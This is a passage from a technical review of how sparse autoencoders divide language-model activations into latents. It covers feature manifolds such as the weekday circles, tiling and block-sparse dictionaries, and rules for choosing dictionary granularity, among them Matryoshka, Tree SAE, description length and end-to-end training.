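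More importantly for labels, the description score depends only on when a latent fires, and this SAE's encoder was trained. The version with a fixed encoder is a better control, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 (guessing would give 0.5). So a high description score is some evidence that training found a meaningful pattern of firing, but poor evidence that the latent's decoder direction belongs to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that latents can score well even on a GPT-2 with random weights, which is a similar reason for caution.

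The test used random texts as its inactive examples, so it could not show whether the trained SAE's latents were better at separating near misses. Chanin's audit suggests that imprecise tests may explain some of the other similarities too. The usual probing test could reliably distinguish two single runs only if they differed by at least 0.035, and the fully trained SAE beat the one with a fixed decoder by only 0.029. However, Korznikov and colleagues averaged three training runs, which reduces the noise. A newer version of the probing test, with 113 data sets instead of five, could reliably detect a difference of 0.004. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the evaluations but do not reject SAEs as a method.

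Their experiments with artificial data raise a separate concern about narrow features. They built activation vectors from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE. All four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Narrow concepts tend to be rare, so an SAE may be most likely to get them wrong, even when its reconstruction looks good.

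### Whether a narrow label predicts a narrow effect

A label based on firing describes the texts that activate a latent. The evidence is weak that steering with that latent changes the network's behaviour in an equally specific way. According to Hoang and colleagues, *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods and found that SAE latents were unreliable and simpler methods often worked better. Durmus and colleagues (2024) found effects on behaviour that they had not expected from the texts that activate a latent.

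Arad and colleagues (2025), also summarised by Hoang and colleagues, offer a partial explanation. They distinguish latents that mainly capture patterns in the input from latents that have an understandable effect on the output. A label could describe precisely and accurately when a latent of the first kind fires, even if that latent is of little use for steering. Poor steering is therefore a reason not to read the label as a description of the latent's effect, but it isn't enough to show that the label is wrong.

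Successful steering would not show that the effect is narrow either, unless the test also measured neighbouring concepts. If adding the contract latent's direction makes a model write more contract clauses, court judgments and statutes, "legal text" describes the effect better than "contracts".

In their audit of neuron descriptions, Huang and colleagues also ran interchange interventions on GPT-2 XL. For example, they copied selected neurons' values from a prompt about another year into the run on "The year after 2023 is". On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions worked about as well as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen by measuring which ones fired on the relevant words worked much better, though it still took hundreds of them. The activations therefore contained information about the neurons' causal role that the descriptions had lost.

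### What would justify a fine-grained label

The narrow label for the contract latent has to predict the latent's activations more accurately than "legal text" does on texts where the two labels disagree. If the narrow label is right, the latent should fire on many kinds of new contract clauses and stay silent on court judgments, statutes and other legal writing that researchers have chosen for its content.

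This takes more texts than the usual tests include. If the latent fires on none of 50 other legal texts, its true firing rate on such texts could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Other legal text is ten times as common as contract clauses in this example, so more than a third of the latent's activity could come from outside contracts. Showing that this share is below 5% would require a test in which the latent fires on none of about 570 such texts.

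Even a label that passes this test describes only when the latent fires. Showing that the network distinguishes contract clauses from other legal text also requires an intervention, such as swapping the latent with its sibling for court judgments. If the swap changes the continuation in the expected way, and swaps between arbitrary parts of the same concept do not, the evidence supports the narrow label both for when the latent fires and for what it contributes to the network. If the swap has no effect in a test sensitive enough to detect one, "contract clauses" may still correctly describe when the latent fires, but "legal text" is the safer description of its contribution.

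## Continuous quantities divided into separate features

Besides categories like contract clauses, networks represent continuous quantities, such as temperature, the year, or the angle of a curve in an image. The activations for such a quantity can form a manifold, a curved set of points along which the quantity changes smoothly. An SAE has to describe the manifold with separate latents, and nothing about the quantity determines how many it should use.

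### Dividing a circle

Suppose a network represents a compass heading as a point on a circle of radius one, and a dictionary has $n$ evenly spaced directions in the circle's plane. Only the latent nearest to the point fires, at whatever strength gives the smallest error. If the point is at an angle $\varphi$ from the latent's direction, the best strength is $\cos\varphi$, which leaves an error of length $\sin\varphi$. The error is largest when the point is halfway between two adjacent directions, where $\varphi = \pi/n$ and the error is $\sin(\pi/n)$.

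| Latents | Arc per latent | Worst error | Distance between neighbouring directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45° | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 32 | 11.25° | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Each doubling roughly halves the worst error, so a wider dictionary always reconstructs the circle better. An observer could label the 8 latents "north", "north-east" and so on, while the 32 latents would match the traditional points of the compass, such as "north by east". Every label would be accurate, but the network would still represent only one variable, the heading. The positions of the boundaries are arbitrary too, because rotating all the directions together leaves the worst error unchanged.

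The last column shows how far the activation moves if we swap one latent for its neighbour at a strength of one. If later layers respond smoothly to the heading, neighbouring latents become role-equivalent at any fixed tolerance once the dictionary is wide enough. The latents as a whole still do not form a single group, because role-equivalence is not transitive and the latents for north and south remain far apart.

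Four latents pointing north, south, east and west can describe the circle exactly if up to two can fire at once, but their activations sum to $4/\pi \approx 1.27$ on average. With 32 latents firing one at a time, the sum is almost exactly 1 on average, and the average squared error is 0.003. If the loss includes a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of activations, the 32 latents have the lower loss whenever $\lambda$ is above about 0.012. Even a weak penalty can therefore favour many narrow "concepts" over a few general coordinates.

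### Circles for days and months

The best-known circles in language models represent days and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found them by grouping an SAE's decoder directions by cosine similarity and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, the groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each produced a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

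"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift divides it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. A circle meets this definition because the two coordinates of a point on it constrain each other. The definition is statistical, so meeting it does not show whether the network uses the circle.

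To test that, Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Both did better on months, where Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. The researchers found a plane in which the activations at the token for the starting day or month formed a circle. They moved the activation to another day's point on that circle and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the models' preference between the old and new answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they moved Mistral's activation to points across the whole plane, its answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

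This is good evidence that the two models use the plane as a unit. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the weekday prompts correctly, so having a circle does not guarantee that a model can do arithmetic with it.

The experiment leaves open whether every point on the circle has a meaning. In ordinary text, Engels and colleagues found seven clusters of activations with nothing between neighbouring days. But in Mistral, the phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activation for Monday towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle might represent time continuously.

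### Capture, tiling and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an SAE can describe a manifold. In global capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the manifold, and their strengths vary together as the quantity changes. In local tiling, each latent fires on only one stretch of the manifold, as in the compass example. Real SAEs often mix the two, a pattern the researchers call dilution, in which many overlapping latents fire but no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

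They produced all of these outcomes with artificial data built from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices. TopK SAEs with 512 latents captured the manifolds best with about four active latents per input. The SAEs broke the manifolds into pieces when fewer latents were active and diluted them when more were. A training setting can therefore affect whether a continuous quantity appears as one group or many narrow latents, even when the data stay the same.

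For a real model, the researchers trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens. They examined manifolds for concepts such as temperature, colour and age, and kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed it. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the manifold's dimension, as expected from dilution. This result is an average over manifolds and SAE designs, so some quantities may have more compact descriptions than others.

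In most of the SAEs, some latents for years fired on years with the same last digit, and others carried information about the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 does not cover a continuous stretch of time, but it could still reflect something the network uses, because a model that writes out a year has to get the last digit right.

No single latent represents the quantity, so Bhalla and colleagues tried to find the groups of latents that do. They fitted an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, to estimate which latents directly promote or suppress one another's firing. In a test on three manifolds, with three latents each, this method separated the groups well, but cosine similarity between decoder directions did not. Latents that tile a circle can point in opposite directions and never fire together, so strong mutual exclusion can be a better sign than cosine similarity that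 they belong to the same quantity. The researchers describe this grouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things at once make it unreliable.

### When extra latents go to tiling

The extra latents in a wider dictionary could go to finer tiles or to rarer concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models this allocation by assuming that each latent goes wherever it lowers the loss most. In the model, the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so a larger $\alpha$ makes rare features rarer. A discrete feature needs only one latent, but a manifold can use many, and $n$ latents leave a loss proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. With a larger $\beta$, the benefit of each additional tile shrinks faster.

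Suppose the most common feature is a manifold and all the others are discrete. Leaving the sparsity penalty aside, an extra latent for a manifold that already has $n$ lowers the loss by about $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$. A first latent for the $i$-th feature lowers it by $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in the same units. The two gains are equal when

$$n \approx \beta^{1/(1+\beta)}\; i^{(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, the exponent of $i$ is greater than one, so the manifold takes a growing share of the dictionary. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the manifold has about 100 million latents when three million other features have one each. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a much smaller $\beta$, Michaud and colleagues likewise found that an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only three million features. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features discovered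 grows in proportion to the SAE's width.

The researchers leave open which case describes real SAEs. They measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for artificial data on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. They suggest that $\alpha$ could be 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope SAEs, but this seems to be a mistake. The measured slopes of log frequency against log rank were $-0.57$ and $-0.74$, and their formula gives a slope of $-(1+\alpha)$. That would make $\alpha$ negative, which favours new features over tiling. But they also point out that tiling and absorption can themselves change how often latents fire, so these slopes may be weak evidence about the underlying features.

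Decoder directions offer another check, since latents that tile a circle very finely should have neighbours pointing in nearly the same direction. If 32 latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.98. In some Gemma Scope SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97, and in the one SAE examined, those neighbours never fired. This is evidence against very fine tiling of circles, but not against coarser tiling, because eight evenly spaced directions have neighbours with a similarity of only 0.71. SAEs for the image model Inception-v1 had many more nearly parallel latents, although some of these may be duplicates.

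Michaud and colleagues also found that tiling stopped early if the artificial data varied in strength as well as position. When the distance from the centre ranged from 0.5 to 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction. The circles that Engels and colleagues found also vary in strength, so Michaud and colleagues consider this their best argument that manifolds might not take up most of a real dictionary.

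### The shapes an encoder can pick out

Varying strength prevents tiling, probably because of the shape of the region in which a latent fires. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. On a circle of radius 1, a boundary 0.92 from the centre cuts off an arc of 45°. At radius 2, the same boundary cuts off 125°, and at any radius below 0.92 the latent never fires. Narrow tiles therefore work only if the strength, which is the radius here, stays nearly constant. In TopK SAEs, a latent fires when its activation is among the k largest, which produces wedges that depend more on angle than on strength. A TopK SAE could therefore tile data that a ReLU SAE would describe with a few general directions.

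These shapes also affect which categories an SAE can find. Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial clusters in two dimensions, some of which no straight line could separate from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1, meaning no false positives or missed cases, for a cluster that a line could separate, but never scored above 0.5 for one that a line could not.

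TopK SAEs had trouble with clusters of different dimensions because they use the same number of latents for every input. In a test with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, they explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when they used more active latents than the cluster had dimensions.

The researchers designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both problems. It measures the distance from an activation to a set of learned points and lets the number of active latents vary. Its best latents had a perfect score on both kinds of two-dimensional cluster, but it also divided one cluster in two. Hindupur and colleagues warn that with too much sparsity, its latents may represent special cases instead of general concepts. A more flexible encoder can follow the shape of a concept more closely, but it doesn't determine how many latents the concept should have.

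### Blocks of directions

Block-sparse featurizers avoid some tiling by changing the basic unit from a direction to a small group of directions, called a block. In the version that Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, developed, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g.$$

Here $S$ is the set of active blocks, $D_g$ contains the $b$ directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ is a list of $b$ numbers, which may be negative. The sparsity rule limits how many blocks are active but not how the numbers vary within a block. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and its direction gives the position on the manifold. For the compass, one block with $b = 2$ and $z = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ reconstructs every heading $\theta$ exactly, and $z$ always has length 1. The dictionary then has one entry for heading, and the coordinates within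 that entry specify the angle.

In a test with known manifolds, individual blocks recovered 93 to 97% of the variance in a manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for latents in a TopK SAE. Blocks were then trained on DINOv3, an image model, to measure how many bits it would take to transmit the model's activations. Identifying which blocks are active takes fewer bits than identifying individual directions. For example, it takes about 26 bits to specify 5 active blocks out of 100, but about 83 to specify 15 active directions out of 300. The total description was shortest with blocks of two to four directions. Even blocks with 16 available directions used only about three on average, so the number of dimensions per concept seems less arbitrary than the number of tiles.

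Fel and colleagues also revisited a well-known example in InceptionV1, an image model with neurons that detect curves at different orientations. SAE latents for this model divide the orientations more finely than the neurons do, with each latent covering a narrow range. A single block stayed active across all 360° and reconstructed the whole range as one connected manifold. The researchers attribute the many latents to the SAE, not the network. That is plausible for the SAE's latents, but the network's own neurons also divide the orientations, and later layers receive their outputs. Some division into ranges therefore belongs to the network, even if orientation forms a single manifold.

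In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested blocks independently on 128 artificial features, half straight lines and half curved. Blocks had an average recovery score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.36 for single SAE latents and at most 0.65 for groups of latents formed after training. When some features tended to occur together, the score for blocks stayed at 0.77, while the best score for grouped latents fell to 0.59.

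Blocks still split some manifolds, almost always into two. Which manifolds split varied with the seed, and every feature had a single block in at least one of ten runs, so the data alone did not determine the splits. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting with a rule that stops two blocks with overlapping directions from firing on the same input. In the test with correlated features, this raised the share of manifolds that a block recovered well from 77% to 90%.

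The opposite problem also occurred, and one block sometimes represented up to three unrelated linear features. Jerpelea and Ananthram report that in the image models DINOv3 and CLIP, most features were split among several blocks, and that they had to ablate quite a few blocks at once to see the effect on a feature. Blocks match continuous quantities better than single latents do, but their boundaries can also be artefacts of training.

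### When a tile marks a real distinction

A tile can match a distinction in the network if later computation turns the continuous quantity into categories. Suppose a later neuron reads the compass heading $\theta$ and outputs $\max(0, \cos\theta - 0.9)$, so it is active only within about 26° of north. In the dictionary with eight latents, swapping "north" for "north-east" turns this neuron off, while swapping "east" for "south-east" has no effect. With 32 latents, five lie inside the arc where the neuron is active. The neuron's response varies smoothly within that arc, so the boundaries between those five do not correspond to any threshold.

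In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) looked for such thresholds on the weekday circle. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and moved the activation around it in equal steps. In layer 2, these steps changed the model's output little near each day and rapidly in between, while in layer 28, near the end of the model, the output changed more smoothly. Later layers therefore seem to turn a continuous change in the activation into something closer to seven categories. Bhalla and colleagues had reported smooth changes in output when they moved activations between days, but a smooth response may depend on how few layers remain after the intervention.

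The researchers also tested whether the space between days represents the time of day. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The researchers then prompted the model to predict an hour with phrases such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the ring, based on the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by between one and two hours. The shift that Engels and colleagues observed for early and late times is real, but the model does not seem to represent the hour that way.

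Activations for prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", did not fill the gaps either. They mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the ring as the prompt became less certain. In web text, the activations formed seven clusters after Gupta and colleagues removed the shift that the preceding words cause for all days alike.

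Seven latents, one for each day of the week, would therefore match the network better than one continuous coordinate or 14 latents for half-days. Part of the step pattern seen in steering comes from the output scores for the weekday names, which makes that evidence less certain. A weaker step pattern remained when the researchers excluded those scores. Weekdays also have only seven names, so quantities such as temperature or colour may behave differently.

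Swapping neighbouring latents could test this for other quantities, as long as the swaps being compared move the activation equally far. Swaps in a finer dictionary move it less, so a small effect could just mean that the latents are close together. If an SAE had 14 latents evenly spaced around the circle of weekdays, two for each day, replacing the earlier Monday latent with the later one would move the activation exactly as far as replacing the later Monday latent with the earlier Tuesday one. The two swaps should have similar effects if the network treats the circle as continuous, but only the swap from Monday to Tuesday should change the output much if the network has seven categories.

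The result may differ between components, as in the earlier example with two readers. A component that helps predict a temperature in degrees might respond smoothly along the whole scale, while the response of one that helps choose between "rain" and "snow" might change sharply near freezing. A boundary between latents at 0°C would then mark a real distinction only for the second component.

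## Ways of choosing how fine a dictionary should be

A dictionary of 65,536 latents contains more than two billion pairs, so nobody can swap the latents in every pair to find out which distinctions the network uses. Researchers need a rule that sets how fine the dictionary is during training or groups its latents afterwards. Proposed rules rely on hierarchy, description length, effects on the output, grouping by hand, and the task.

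### Keeping general and specific latents together

Matryoshka SAEs take their name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries at once, each containing all the smaller ones. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone and $M$ is the set of dictionary sizes, the loss is

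$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The smallest dictionary has too few latents for narrow concepts, so it does best with general ones. The nested errors also penalize absorption. In the earlier example, the activation vector for "short" was $p + c$, where $p$ stands for "starts with S" and $c$ for the word itself. Suppose the small dictionary has a latent for $p$, and only the full one has a latent for "short". If the S latent stays off for "short", the sum of the full dictionary's activations falls from 2 to 1.41, but the small dictionary's error on that word rises from 1 to 2. With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the full dictionary's activations, absorption lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.7.

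Bussmann and colleagues nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They compared the result with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, with about 40 active latents per token in each:

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training the Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer than training the BatchTopK SAE. When more latents were active, the model predicted text about equally well from either SAE's reconstruction, so the extra variance that BatchTopK explained seems to matter little for prediction. As dictionaries widened, the Matryoshka SAE's scores on most tests held steady or improved, while those of other designs often fell.

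For a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the general latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general latent that still fired on "Lily".

Nesting does not remove hedging, however, because the smallest dictionary is a narrow one. In the earlier example, a fifth of dog tokens concerned labradors, and a dog latent without a labrador latent beside it did best by writing $g + 0.2\,l$. Suppose a small dictionary has only the dog latent and a larger one adds a labrador latent. If the dog latent writes $g + a\,l$ every time, the two errors sum to

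$$0.2(1-a)^2 + 0.8a^2 + 0.8a^2,$$

which is smallest at $a \approx 0.11$. If the labrador latent appears only in the largest of five nested dictionaries, the best value is about 0.17. The dog latent keeps much of the labrador direction, and how much depends on the sizes the researcher chose.

The nested losses also do little to limit splitting among the specific latents. The last 34,816 latents in the Gemma dictionary contribute only to the final reconstruction, where splitting can lower the error even if no later layer uses the distinction.

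*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each specific latent has a parent and can fire only when its parent fires. The loss again adds up the errors at several levels, starting with the most general latents. During training, the algorithm periodically takes latents that have stopped firing and gives them to the parents with the most accumulated error per child. A parent therefore gains children because its inputs are common or hard to reconstruct, regardless of whether the network uses the differences between those inputs.

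Two latents can fire together without being parent and child. Cao and colleagues found a latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", that was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. They therefore train a linear probe to find the direction that best predicts when the child fires, and also require both latents' decoder directions to align with it. This excludes the political latent as a child of the time latent. But the probe is trained on the child latent's own activations, so meeting this condition shows that the two latents belong together, not that the network uses either.

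In SAEs for GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs. The Tree SAEs reconstructed the activations better than Matryoshka and TopK SAEs, and more of their parent-child pairs met both conditions. But the rigid tree left more latents that never fired. The researcher still chooses the number of levels and the number of latents in each.

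### Counting the bits in a description

Hierarchy gives no reason to stop adding specific latents, but a wider dictionary does make each active latent more expensive to name. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending someone the activations in compressed form, together with the decoder that rebuilds them. For each token, the sender has to specify which latents are active and how strongly. With $L_0$ active latents out of $D$, and $B$ bits for each strength, the message needs at most about

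$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. Among SAEs with the same error, the rule is to choose the one with the shortest message. The decoder also takes bits to send, but the sender transmits it only once, so its share becomes negligible over a large data set.

Quadrupling the width adds two bits to the index of each active latent, or 80 bits per token with 40 active latents. If each activation strength takes seven bits, widening a dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents lengthens the message from 840 bits to 920. The wider SAE has to offset this increase through better reconstruction or fewer active latents. If the error stays the same, the average number of active latents has to fall from 40 to about 36.5.

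Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to a public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on average. The message takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 entries of the activation vector. For a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, they report 13,993 bits. Their formula gives about 2,006, so they seem to have multiplied by the seven bits for the strength instead of adding them. A 2,006-bit message would still be longer than the SAE's, though the SAE loses 7% of the variance and the other two methods lose none.

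They also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared the SAEs that had equal error. The shortest descriptions used latents for pen strokes that several digits share. Wider, sparser SAEs had latents resembling whole digits from the data, and narrower, denser ones had latents for small fragments.

Description length can also be used to decide whether two concepts should have a combined latent. Suppose concepts A and B each occur on 10% of inputs, and the sender codes each latent separately. One dictionary has a latent for each concept, while another has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together.

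| How often A and B occur together | L0: two latents | L0: three latents | Bits: two latents | Bits: three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

The combined latent lowers L0 in both cases, but it shortens the description only when the concepts occur together often. Minimizing description length therefore avoids some of the combined latents that a sparsity penalty favors. But it still depends on the statistics of the data, so two concepts that usually appear together get a combined latent even if the network processes them separately.

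The rule is harder to apply when SAEs have different errors, as they usually do. The SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small show the problem. With seven bits per strength, the formula gives:

| Width | L0 | Error | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 |

To compare dictionaries of different widths, one can also count the bits needed to send the remaining error to some fixed precision. If the error is Gaussian noise spread evenly over $k$ dimensions, reducing it from $E_1$ to $E_2$ saves $\tfrac{k}{2}\log_2(E_1/E_2)$ bits. The total number of bits is smallest at a width of 49,152 when $k = 768$ and at a width of 768 when $k = 384$, so halving the assumed number of noise dimensions reduces the preferred width by a factor of 64.

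Fel and colleagues chose a block size using a score that penalized both the remaining error and the dictionary itself. The best block size, one aspect of the dictionary's granularity, decreased as the dictionary widened.

The code used to name latents also affects how fine a dictionary should be. Naming one of 65,536 latents takes 16 bits, but if the receiver already knows that "dog" is active and "dog" has 16 children, naming "labrador" takes only four more. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest tree-shaped dictionaries for this reason. Narrow latents in these dictionaries take few extra bits to name, so the penalty on dictionary width does less to prevent splitting.

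### Fewer active latents or purer ones

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) uses a different part of information theory, rate-distortion theory, which studies how short a message can be for a given error. The paper measures the rate by L0 and the distortion by the squared error. This rate leaves out the bits needed to identify which latents are active, so quadrupling the width doesn't change the rate if L0 stays at 40. The rate therefore gives no reason to prefer a narrower dictionary.

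They add a third quantity, polysemanticity, which measures how far latents mix concepts. If $d_i$ are the directions of $m$ latents and $v_\ell$ are the true concept directions, it is

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \Big(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\Big).$$

A latent that matches one concept adds nothing to the sum, while one that mixes two perpendicular concepts equally adds 0.5. Mencattini and colleagues prove that a stricter limit on $P$ can never improve the best combination of L0 and error, because it leaves fewer dictionaries to choose from. Their more informative result is about when a stricter limit makes that combination worse.

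Suppose there are three perpendicular concept directions of length one, but only two latents, each either fully on or off. Leaving out a concept gives an average error equal to that concept's frequency. Merging two concepts into one latent gives an average error equal to the probability that exactly one of them is present. If each concept occurs on 10% of inputs and two of them occur together on 8%, merging those two gives an error of 0.04, compared with 0.10 for leaving one concept out. Merging can give the lower error even when the concepts are uncorrelated. If all three occur independently on 60% of inputs, the error is 0.48 for merging two and 0.60 for leaving one out.

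This example explains why a narrow dictionary can be too coarse, but it is less useful for judging whether a wide one is too fine, because it depends on having fewer latents than concepts. Mencattini and colleagues argue that reducing polysemanticity without raising L0 or reconstruction error requires different training data. Matryoshka SAEs are consistent with this, because they reduce absorption but have slightly worse reconstruction.

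The researchers also use their theorem to check nine measures from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. When one SAE has both fewer active latents and a lower error than another, they expect a good measure to rate the first as no purer than the second. Among TopK SAEs for Gemma, description scores violated this expectation in 89% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The best measure, probing with a few latents, violated it in 35%. These figures are weaker evidence against the measures than they seem, because the theorem concerns the purest SAE possible at each L0 and error, and nobody trained these SAEs to be as pure as possible.

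### Training on the network's output

Unlike the rules so far, end-to-end SAEs take account of what later layers do, by changing the loss. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, feed the SAE's reconstruction into the rest of the network. They penalise the difference between the resulting next-token probabilities and the original ones, along with the usual sum of the SAE's activations. A second version also penalises errors in the later layers' activations, so that the network computes its output in a similar way to the original.

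They compared three SAEs for GPT-2 small that raised the model's prediction loss by similar amounts:

| Training | L0 | Latents that fire | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

An ordinary SAE uses many latents to represent variation that hardly affects the model's predictions. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary SAE training.

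It is less clear whether this training merges role-equivalent latents or only drops weak ones. The three base64 latents share a direction and differ only in their small offsets. If later layers ignore the offsets, including them no longer lowers the loss and slightly raises the penalty, so training should remove them. But three latents that write the same direction, each for its own kind of string, give the same output and penalty as one latent that fires on all three kinds. The end-to-end loss therefore gives no reason to merge them, even though it removes the reason to split. Penalizing the bits needed to identify which latent fired would give a reason to merge, since distinguishing three equally common latents takes about 1.58 bits each time one fires.

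Absorption survives for a similar reason. A dictionary with absorption can reconstruct the same activation vector as one without it. The network's output is then the same, so the sparsity penalty still favours absorption. The same is true of a latent for "blue square".

Braun and colleagues looked for splitting by measuring the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour. The average was 0.166 lower in the end-to-end SAE than in the ordinary one, and 0.04 lower in the version with later layers. This could mean less splitting, but dropping whole clusters of unimportant latents would also lower the average. The cluster of 593 latents described earlier looks like a case of dropping, because the output barely depended on the direction they shared. Swapping the remaining siblings could show whether end-to-end training keeps only distinctions that the network uses.

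The simpler end-to-end version also produced much larger reconstruction errors in later layers, even though the final predictions were similar, so the network may have computed them in an unusual way. Its latents were not robust across seeds either. In both versions, the researcher still chooses the sparsity penalty and the width. Raising the learning rate also reduces the number of latents that fire, while barely worsening the tradeoff between L0 and prediction loss, so the number of latents that fire is not a count of the network's features.

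### Keeping the latents that matter for prediction

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train on reconstruction but use the network's predictions to select latents. They start from a public Matryoshka SAE for Gemma-2-2B and give latent $j$ the score

$$A_j = \text{99th percentile over tokens of } \big|f_j(x)\; g(x)\cdot d_j\big|,$$

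where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to the activation vector. The product estimates how much the latent's contribution affects the loss. They rank the latents in the smallest nested dictionary and keep the fewest that account for 90% of the total score. They then copy the encoder directions of these latents into a new SAE, freeze them, reset everything else and train again.

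After seven rounds, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. As a check, Martin-Linares and Ling trained another SAE with 197 random encoder directions in their place. The random latents almost stopped firing during training, while the selected ones stayed active. SAEs built around the selected latents had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and did better on the RAVEL interchange test, but their description scores fell sharply when few latents could be active.

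The procedure ranks latents one at a time and never merges them. If two role-equivalent latents each fire on 2% of tokens and have large effects, it keeps both. But suppose a latent that fires on 1.5% of tokens splits into two that fire on 0.75% each. As the formula stands, both score zero because each is inactive on more than 99% of tokens, so the procedure drops a concept it might have kept if the latent had not split. It therefore tends to produce a coarse dictionary by excluding rare latents, however strongly they affect the tokens on which they fire.

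The same gradient could help identify latents to merge. To a first approximation, replacing latent A with latent B changes the loss by $f_A(x)\,g(x)\cdot(d_B - d_A)$. If this change is close to zero on every token where A is active, and the reverse swap also has little effect, the two latents are candidates for merging. This would test only whether they affect the prediction loss in the same way, and that loss can stay the same while the probabilities of other words change.

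The selected set also depends on the sparsity setting. In a trial of four rounds, many latents survived from one round to the next only with targets of 160 or 320 active latents. With targets of 20 to 80, few survived, and with 640, training could collapse. The researchers used 320, so the 197 latents are reproducible under one choice of settings but are not an inventory of what the model uses.

### Grouping latents after training

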